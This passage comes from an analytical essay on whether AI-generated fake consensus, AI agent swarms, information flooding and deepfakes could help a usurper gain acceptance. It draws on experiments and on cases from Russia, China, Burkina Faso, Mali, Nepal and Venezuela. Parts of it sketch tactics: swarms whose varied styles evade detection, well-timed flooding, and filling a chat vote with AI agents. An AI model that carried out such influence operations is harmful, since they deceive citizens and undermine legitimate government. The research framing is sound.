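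Romania in December 1989 is a partial example of manufactured agreement failing. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government assembled a crowd in Bucharest to applaud him, but part of the crowd began to jeer while state television was broadcasting live. The rally had exposed opposition to him, and he fled the next day. Protests had already begun in another city and the army was about to change sides, so the jeering was only one cause of his fall.

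### Do people conform to groups of AI agents?

Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, found that just a few forged comments were enough to bias readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction. They also tested three kinds of advance warning. The only one that worked was a rebuttal of the same arguments the comments later made, and its protection soon wore off.

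People are much more likely to go along with a majority that seems to come from their own group. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people repeated a group's obviously wrong answer about 32 percent of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 version in which the figure was 58 percent when the others belonged to the participant's own group and 8 percent when they were outsiders. Fake accounts that pass for neighbors should therefore be far more effective than accounts that seem foreign.

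People might also treat AI agents as outsiders, or as a single system speaking through several agents. Earlier studies with robots had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) lists one version of Asch's experiment in which people did not conform to robots, another in which they did, and a third in which children conformed while adults tended to resist.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues, such as whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of agents. When three agents disagreed with a participant, the participant's opinion moved toward theirs by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. A single agent moved people 0.16 points away from its position.

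| Number of AI agents | Said their opinion had changed when the agents disagreed | Said they felt pressure to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 3% |
| 3 | 29% | 12% |
| 5 | 37% | 20% |

However, the measured shift was no larger with five agents than with three, and more people rejected the five agents' arguments. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique. People felt more pressure to fit in with a larger group, but did not find its arguments more accurate.

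In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied questions of fact separately from questions of value. Each of their 127 participants chatted with three AI agents over four rounds. On factual statements, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant from the start, and least when two of the three took the participant's side. On policy preferences and other values, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Some participants resisted changing their minds when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, because they suspected coordination.

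If these results carry over to politics, a false majority would change people's expectation that the general will still be in power next month, a factual question, more easily than their view of his legitimacy, which is a question of value. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that people relied more on the majority view of a panel of AI advisers when the panel was closer to unanimous. The effect was strongest when they estimated income, where they were more likely to think the AI knowledgeable. But Song and colleagues found no sign that people took agreement among agents as evidence of accuracy, and all of these experiments were short.

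Participants in the chatbot experiments also knew that they were dealing with AI, whereas a fake account pretends to be a person. Suspecting that an account is a bot may not protect people much. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a bot with accurate information joined some small social networks. About 51 percent of people in those networks reported interacting with a bot, compared with 22 percent in networks without one. The bot still influenced beliefs, and 70 percent of participants chose to follow it at least once, though its accuracy may have helped.

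The share of agents in a group also matters, and a larger share does not always help whoever controls them. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape to one another in random pairs for 40 rounds. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they helped it agree on a human description. When they made up a third, they supplied 61 percent of the words in the final descriptions, but agreement was 23 percent weaker than in groups of people alone. At three quarters, agreement was strong again, but on the agents' description. The agents had not been told to make their description prevail, and people don't have strong feelings about an abstract shape. Still, the result suggests that a moderate number of fake accounts might break up a real consensus without replacing it. That could be enough for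 a usurper who only needs opponents to be unsure of one another.

### Does looking popular make a ruler popular?

The evidence that apparent popularity creates real approval is weaker than the evidence that it produces silence. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021. About two thirds of Russians then told pollsters that they supported President Vladimir Putin, a high figure but well below his earlier peak. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some respondents that a strong and stable majority supported him, and others that his support was lower than in recent years.

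The first version had no detectable effect on people's own support. The second reduced it by 6 to 11 percentage points.

Buckley and colleagues also checked whether people had only become more willing to admit their doubts. They gave some respondents a list of foreign politicians and others the same list with Russia's president added, and asked each person only how many they supported. If the averages were 1.2 and 1.8, about 60 percent would support the president, but no individual would have revealed whether they did. Support fell in this test too, so some of the drop was probably sincere.

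Russians had heard for twenty years that Putin was popular, so the favorable version told them little. People don't know how popular an unknown colonel is, so false claims about his popularity might sway them more. Even for Putin, the appearance of support sometimes seems to have led more people to express it. His approval rating rose above 80 percent after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *Authoritarian rallying as reputational cascade*, which draws on a survey of the same people before and after the annexation, attributes at least part of the rise to people joining in insincerely.

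Official election results may influence people more than posts do. In a survey experiment with a representative sample of Russians, Arbuzova found that reported election outcomes changed how legitimate people thought the government was. Overwhelming victories could raise trust in the government, and poor results could reduce that trust. A ruler who would have won anyway therefore has a reason to fake a landslide. But this requires an election, and a new military ruler rarely holds one in his first weeks.

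### The warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) is the best-known warning about manufactured agreement. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

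Older fake accounts often posted the same slogans at the same times, which made them easier to detect. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter during the 2016 American election, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm could avoid some of these limits by joining many separate communities and arguing in each one's style. People who met the same opinion among football fans, churchgoers and trade unionists might conclude that the whole country shared it. The varied styles would also remove the repetition that made Lee and Lee's participants suspicious.

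Schroeder and colleagues also describe how swarms could help someone rule unlawfully. Swarms could spread doubts about election officials and courts until people tolerate "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting its certified result. They could also harass a judge or journalist with thousands of apparently unrelated messages until that person withdraws from public life.

These were forecasts. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026) reported that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale, although the components were advancing quickly. A successful swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

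They expect the first operations to combine AI, which produces, translates and varies messages in bulk, with people, who supply local knowledge and trusted accounts. Ethiopia's government already organizes a "media army" alongside paid activists and influencers. AI could speed up such a network without replacing it. AI also performs worse in many African languages than in English, which hampers both propagandists and the software used to detect them.

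Low internet use in Africa also limits how many people a fake consensus can reach directly. Only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide, and radio remained the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025. But the people who are online include many journalists, officials and politicians, whose posts provide material for the radio programs that everyone else hears. Observers who treat social media as a measure of public feeling could also mistake a fake consensus for national opinion. An army that waits to see how the public reacts, as Guatemala's did in 1993, could today be judging that reaction partly from accounts the ruler controls.

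An account that has posted about football for a year looks more like a real citizen's than one created on the morning of the coup. A plotter who wanted a believable crowd of fake supporters on the first day would therefore have to start building it long before, and risk discovery while doing so.

### Burkina Faso and Mali

Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso on 30 September 2022, is the clearest example of a military ruler whose image owes a great deal to AI. *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré* (Olaigbe, 2026) describes an autocrat who has suspended the constitution, faces accusations of crimes against humanity, and has used AI to obscure that record, particularly through deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people). The campaign presents Traoré as the heir of Thomas Sankara, the revolutionary president whom soldiers killed in 1987. This gives Traoré some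 of the respect that Sankara earned, much as claims of continuity with the past make a new government seem old.

The AI material came too late to explain why people first accepted him, since he probably had substantial support within days of the coup. Videos of AI-generated presenters urging people to back his government were circulating by January 2023, almost four months after the coup, and the many fake songs and celebrity tributes came later.

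The fake support may have helped him stay in power. His government has announced several foiled plots since 2022, and officers considering another would face a leader who looks adored. Some of that adoration is real, some may be expressed out of caution, and some is generated by software, but outsiders can't measure how much of each there is. Fake support could plausibly prolong a ruler's time in power this way, but that is different from shortening the time he needs to gain acceptance at the start.

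Military officers seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021. In September 2026 the Timbuktu Institute, a research center in Dakar, published *Algorithms at War*, a study of how each side in Mali's conflict uses AI. According to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), the jihadist group JNIM has produced fairly basic propaganda posters. Supporters of a Tuareg independence movement invented a fighter called Azzghim, whose fictional attacks on Russian forces spread widely online. Mali's military government and its Russian partner, Africa Corps, use AI most professionally.

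Their material includes fake videos and generated comments, and some of it has received nearly five million views. Views are a poor measure of belief, since one person can watch many times and many viewers may live abroad. The timing of the material is more informative. On 25 April 2026, attackers killed Mali's defense minister and drove Malian and Russian forces out of the town of Kidal. Deepfakes and coordinated campaigns then presented Africa Corps favorably, in an effort to avoid the appearance of defeat. Five years after the second coup, the government and its ally were using AI to keep people expecting them to survive.

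Bakary Sambe, the institute's director, thinks AI amplifies existing divisions in Mali rather than creating new ones. Because every side uses AI, it is also harder for any of them to look like the only choice.

Neither country's experience can show what AI would do in a ruler's first week, because tools this good were not widely available when these officers took power.

### A real vote in Nepal

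Genuine agreement formed online much faster in Nepal in September 2025. After the government blocked most large social media platforms, young people protested against the ban and against corruption. Police killed at least 19 of them on 8 September, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. Protesters then met on the chat service Discord, in a group of more than 100,000 members. They debated who should lead an interim government, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won their vote. After talks involving the army and protest representatives, the president swore her in on 12 September, three days after Oli resigned.

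Karki's case shows that a new leader can gain standing within days when people can watch one another agree. The members of the group heard the same debate and saw the same result. But Karki had not seized power, so her case is weak evidence of how people would treat a usurper.

The vote was only part of the reason Nepalis accepted Karki. She already had a reputation for opposing corruption, the president appointed her, and she was only a caretaker, with an election following within months on the official timetable. The vote was also a weak measure of opinion. Several thousand people took part in a country of about 30 million, and nobody could be sure that they all lived in Nepal or voted only once.

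A usurper could fake this kind of online debate by filling a chat group with AI agents, having them argue convincingly for two days and then announcing that the people had chosen him. Real participants would struggle to tell which of the others were human. But they could compare the result with what they saw in the streets, and in Nepal, street protesters had already forced out a prime minister.

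### When people discover the fakery

Exposure can hurt a ruler who fakes support, especially among people whose backing is hard to do without. Gorelik, in *Can pro-government rallies actually weaken autocrats?*, ran survey experiments in Belarus and Russia in which some people were told that participants in pro-government rallies had attended because they were pressured or rewarded. Learning this could make the regime seem less popular, and pressure from employers had the largest effect. In Russia, Putin's supporters, especially moderate ones, revised their view of his popularity more than his opponents did. In Belarus, people with neutral views responded most.

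Faked elections can also lose a ruling party support. After Russia's 2016 parliamentary election, Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) asked Russians about an imaginary candidate from the ruling party. Respondents were less likely to vote for him if they read that he had stuffed ballot boxes, bought votes or intimidated voters. Neither experiment involved fake accounts, which people may consider less serious than fraud or may already expect.

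Exposing fake posts helps the opposition more if it happens before opponents fall silent. Suppose an investigator proves on the first afternoon that 200 of the town's posts are fake. The opponents can see that they wrote 60 of the 100 real posts, and they keep posting. If the proof comes a week later, they have already stopped. Removing the fakes then leaves 40 real posts for the general and none against him, so each opponent still seems to be alone. Some may reason that a popular man would not need to invent supporters, but their doubts stay hidden until one of them speaks.

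A ruler may not mind if his fake supporters are exposed. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that some manipulators might welcome exposure, because it can spread as much confusion as a successful deception. Once people know that many accounts are fake, the ruler can dismiss his real critics as bots, and supporters of the old cabinet have trouble proving that they are real. They can prove it by appearing in public, but that is dangerous in the first week of his rule and may be pointless by the second year. Journalists have exposed the deepfakes that flatter Traoré, but thousands of people still gathered in Ouagadougou on 30 September 2026 to celebrate the fourth anniversary of his coup.

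## Flooding information channels

A ruler who floods information channels buries a fact in so much other material that people look at something else, put off deciding, or give up trying to work out what is true. They often acquiesce to his rule without approving of him. Censorship tries to keep the fact out of reach and persuasion tries to change people's minds, but flooding does neither. It also doesn't require people to believe anything in particular, whereas a ruler who invents supporters wants them to believe something false about public opinion.

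### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts divides Chinese censorship into three methods: fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they say so that others keep quiet, and the government uses it mainly on journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction makes information harder to reach without forbidding it. The best-known example is the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites, though people can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN). Flooding crowds out bad news with distracting material.

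Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax, because both make the truth take more time or money to find. Even a small tax deters most people. Surveys found that only 3 to 5 percent of urban residents used a VPN. Among people who knew they could get around the firewall but didn't, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble. Very few said they were afraid. People who notice censorship often get angry, but only half of internet users knew the firewall existed, which helps explain why so few complained about it.

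Censorship by friction works worst in a crisis, a weakness Roberts called its "Achilles heel" in an interview for Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. When the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, people in mainland China downloaded VPNs (Roberts and a colleague believe millions), and many went on to use other blocked sites. VPN use also rose in the days after a huge explosion in Tianjin in 2015.

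The first days after a seizure of power are a crisis of this kind. People who urgently want to know whether the president is alive will scroll past patriotic slogans, but they will find it harder to ignore twenty conflicting reports about the president. Distracting people should therefore help a new ruler less than sowing doubt in the first week, but more once people return to their routines.

### How Chinese officials changed the subject

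The best evidence on distraction comes from two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people, which an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts that the writers had emailed to the office as proof of completed assignments. Nearly all of the posts came from more than 200 government agencies. The researchers found no sign of automated accounts or of payment per post. Journalists and scholars had long believed that the government paid people to argue with its critics online, supposedly at 50 cents a post.

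The posts rarely argued with anyone. King and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 by hand and found none that defended the government against critics or taunted foreign countries. They estimate that about 80 percent of all the leaked posts were "cheerleading", such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs.

The posts also came in bursts, often around events that might bring crowds together. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent an email about the violence at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development.

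The researchers looked for similar writers elsewhere by selecting accounts that had responded to a county government's posts and had ten or fewer followers. They messaged the owners, posing as ordinary users, and asked in flattering terms whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official name for this work. Among the suspected propaganda writers who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known writers from the leak and 19 percent of other users. Only 6.5 percent of the people contacted replied, but the similar rates among suspected and known writers suggest that the method found the right accounts.

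The well-known figure of 448 million posts a year comes from scaling up the leak.

| Step | Posts in a year |
|---|---|
| Found in the leaked emails | 30,215 |
| All of Zhanggong, allowing for accounts missing from the leak | 154,216 |
| Jiangxi province, at the same rate per internet user | 10.65 million |
| China, at the same rate per internet user | 448 million |

The last two steps assume that Zhanggong was typical. If other districts wrote half as many posts per internet user, the total would be closer to 224 million. King and colleagues could not calculate a formal margin of error.

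Slightly more than half of the 448 million posts went to government websites. The other 212 million appeared among about 80 billion posts on commercial sites, or roughly one in 380. (The researchers give one in 178, which seems to include the posts on government websites.) So few posts could distract people only if they were well timed, and nobody knows whether they did. King and colleagues could not measure how distracting the posts were or whether they prevented any protests. They inferred the posts' purpose from their timing and from instructions to guide opinion during "emergency events".

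Their findings do suggest that the Chinese government fears protests more than criticism. It tolerated a good deal of criticism of its leaders and policies, but tried to stop discussion that could bring people onto the streets. The researchers conclude that one more shared grievance adds little danger because people already know of so many, but that common knowledge of a protest adds a great deal. A usurper could likewise survive everyone knowing that he is unpopular, as long as they don't learn where to gather in protest.

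### What AI adds to a flood

People wrote all of the Zhanggong posts. If AI could write a short post for a hundredth of a cent, a year's worth for all of China would cost about $45,000. Large-scale flooding already happens. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that the Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles on about 150 websites in 2024, which some observers think was partly an attempt to influence chatbots' answers. Schroeder and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment.

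AI can vary and translate the material used to flood a channel, just as it does the posts of fake accounts. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) points out that the varied wording makes software that looks for exact duplicates less effective.

Realistic video is the newest way to flood information channels. During a conflict in the Middle East in June 2025, the three most popular AI-generated clips of missile strikes drew over 100 million views, according to *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026). In Britain, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found that the most common political fakes showed prominent people announcing policies that did not exist, and that obvious glitches had become rarer. In an experiment in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers could not reliably tell real videos from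 fakes. They did worst with fakes of familiar people, whose faces matter most in a coup, and judged only 23 percent of those fakes correctly.

But people still have limited time to check what they read. Suppose a woman needs five minutes to check a report about the president. Two rival reports would take her ten minutes and forty would take more than three hours, so she will probably stop and wait. If she trusts her bishop or a particular radio station, she can ignore all forty and check that one source. AI makes the extra reports very cheap to produce, but it can't easily give a new ruler a source she already trusts.

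Platforms also decide what she sees. If 1,000 genuine posts about the president's arrest were mixed with 9,000 fakes and a platform showed her 50 at random, about 5 would be genuine. If it instead filled half of those 50 places with genuine posts shared by people she knows and the rest at random, she would see 27 or 28 genuine posts. A platform that the ruler doesn't control may work against him. Before Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended accounts linked to the government, which then blocked Facebook. The block kept opponents off the site, but it also meant the government could no longer flood it.

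### When people doubt real evidence

Once people know fakes are easy to make, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war crimes trials, where a commander shown on video giving an unlawful order could say someone had cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges eventually reject it. A usurper might gain just as much if a court had to spend its first week deciding whether a recording is real.

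The war in Iran is a recent example. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them children. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but investigators later confirmed it was real. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI now gives every side in a war a way to dismiss evidence against it. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes how people also use supposed AI-detection results as weapons.

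Examples like this can't show how many people changed their minds, and experiments have had mixed results. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers recognized only 64 percent of authentic clips as real. But they were looking for fakes, knowing that some clips might be AI-generated, so they were probably more suspicious than usual. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them unsure than fooled, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

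The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend on more than 15,000 Americans, who saw a report of a real scandal and then a politician's claim that the report was false. The denials won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when it was a video. They did not reduce general trust in the media. The experiments predate the spread of convincing AI video, so a recording may now offer less protection against such denials. However, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) suggests that people can learn about deceptive tactics without coming to distrust everything.

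Whether people believe a recording, or a claim that it is fake, seems to depend heavily on how much they already trust its source. In July 2023 a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, claimed that a genuine, embarrassing leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, read 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91 percent expressed distrust and only 2 percent believed him. For an actual deepfake of Sudan's army chief, 82 percent of replies expressed distrust and 9 percent expressed trust. The skeptics mostly attacked the reputation of the person who had posted it, and only about a tenth of their reasons concerned AI. People who reply to political posts are not typical citizens, but these results suggest that a general with a poor reputation would gain little by calling a video of his own soldiers fake.

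### Does doubt help a new ruler?

A new ruler needs people to believe, at the least, that power has changed hands, and people who don't trust the news may not believe even that. Iran's government had this problem after decades in power. Alimardani and Rigot report that during the attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed the government was exaggerating the death toll until they saw the damage for themselves. Fake emergency alerts circulated alongside official ones, and people could not tell which were real. A two-day-old government would have even less credibility. Its opponents could circulate fake decrees in its name or a fake video of the general surrendering, and provincial officials who received contradictory orders would have a good excuse to obey none of them. Doubt about whether the takeover is final might also delay the rationalization that Laurin observed once changes seemed certain.

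Confusion can also weaken a new ruler, but on balance it helps whoever already controls the buildings and the weapons. Someone who has stopped believing videos can still see the soldiers outside the ministry. People also need more confidence to resist than to carry on as usual. Suppose 50,000 people in the capital would march if they were sure that soldiers had kidnapped the president. If clear news convinces 80 percent of them, 40,000 march. If contradictory news convinces only 20 percent, 10,000 march. The same confusion might lead half of the provincial tax offices to ignore orders that week from the general who seized power, but he can wait for their money.

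I find the reply convincing for places the ruler physically controls, but much less so elsewhere. In a province where the elected governor is still in office, carrying on as usual means obeying her. Doubt also hurts a ruler who, like Serrano, needs undecided officers to act for him. And holding a building depends on the loyalty of the soldiers inside it.

### Venezuela, April 2002

The events in Venezuela are a test of both arguments, although they happened long before generative AI, and the television stations mostly withheld news instead of spreading conflicting reports. The sources are also partisan. Cannon (2004) notes that the government's supporters call the events a coup, while the opposition calls them a popular insurrection.

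| Date | Events | On television |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | A huge opposition march ends in gunfire near the presidential palace, and the military high command turns against President Hugo Chávez | The government shuts down private stations; later they return and state television goes off the air |
| 12 April | The top general announces that Chávez has resigned; soldiers hold him, and the business leader Pedro Carmona becomes president | Carmona appears beside the heads of the armed forces |
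| 13 April | Crowds demand Chávez's return, army units turn against Carmona, and he resigns | Private stations show soap operas and game shows |
| 14 April | Chávez returns to the palace in the early hours | The revolt finally gets coverage |

Both sides tried to control what people saw. *The Untold Story of Venezuela's 2002 April Crisis* (Caracas Chronicles, 2004), written from an opposition standpoint, recounts that Chávez's government first shut down the private stations, which then conspired to suppress news of his return. *It happened on TV*, in the London Review of Books, describes state television showing old nature documentaries before it went off the air. Beasley-Murray (2002), who was there, recalls that much of the middle class watched soap operas while a revolt took place around them.

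The new government depended on the claim that Chávez had resigned and left a vacancy for Carmona to fill. If he had not resigned, soldiers were holding the elected president prisoner. On 12 April the attorney general said at a press conference that he had seen no proof of a resignation, and stations cut him off. Chávez's ministers then reached foreign networks, and cable television carried the news back into the country, according to *How to Overthrow a Government Pt. 2*, a documentary broadcast by Democracy Now!. From there it spread by word of mouth. *Three Days that Shook the Media* (Giordano, 2002) credits online journalism, but few Venezuelans had internet access at the time.

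This part of the story supports the objection. Carmona needed people to believe one specific claim, and he lost support once they doubted it. The soap operas distracted many people who were unlikely to march for Chávez anyway, while his supporters in the poorer districts had strong reason to look for news elsewhere.

Holding the palace was not enough because Carmona could not keep the army's support. The senior commanders had backed him, but on his first day he dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court, which alarmed officers who wanted to remove Chávez but keep the constitution. General Raúl Baduel's paratroopers in the city of Maracay refused to recognize Carmona. The new government had not replaced the presidential guard, which was still loyal to Chávez and retook the palace from within on 13 April. The same day, the army's commander said he would support the government only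 if it restored the assembly.

In *An Account of April 11-13, 2002, in Venezuela*, which is sympathetic to Chávez, Wilpert argues that the protests inspired the military to bring him back, and says more than 60 people were killed. The crowds probably emboldened the guard. But Carmona's decree had already divided the officers, so Carmona might have fallen even if fewer people had marched.

With today's AI, the plotters could have answered the cable reports with a fake video of Chávez signing his resignation, another of him boarding a plane to Cuba, and a rumor that he was dead. Some of the marchers might have waited a day to find out what was true. The officers had better sources, including a handwritten note from Chávez saying he had not resigned, which a guard smuggled out of the naval base where he was held. An extra day would have saved Carmona only if he had used it to win back the officers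 he had alienated.
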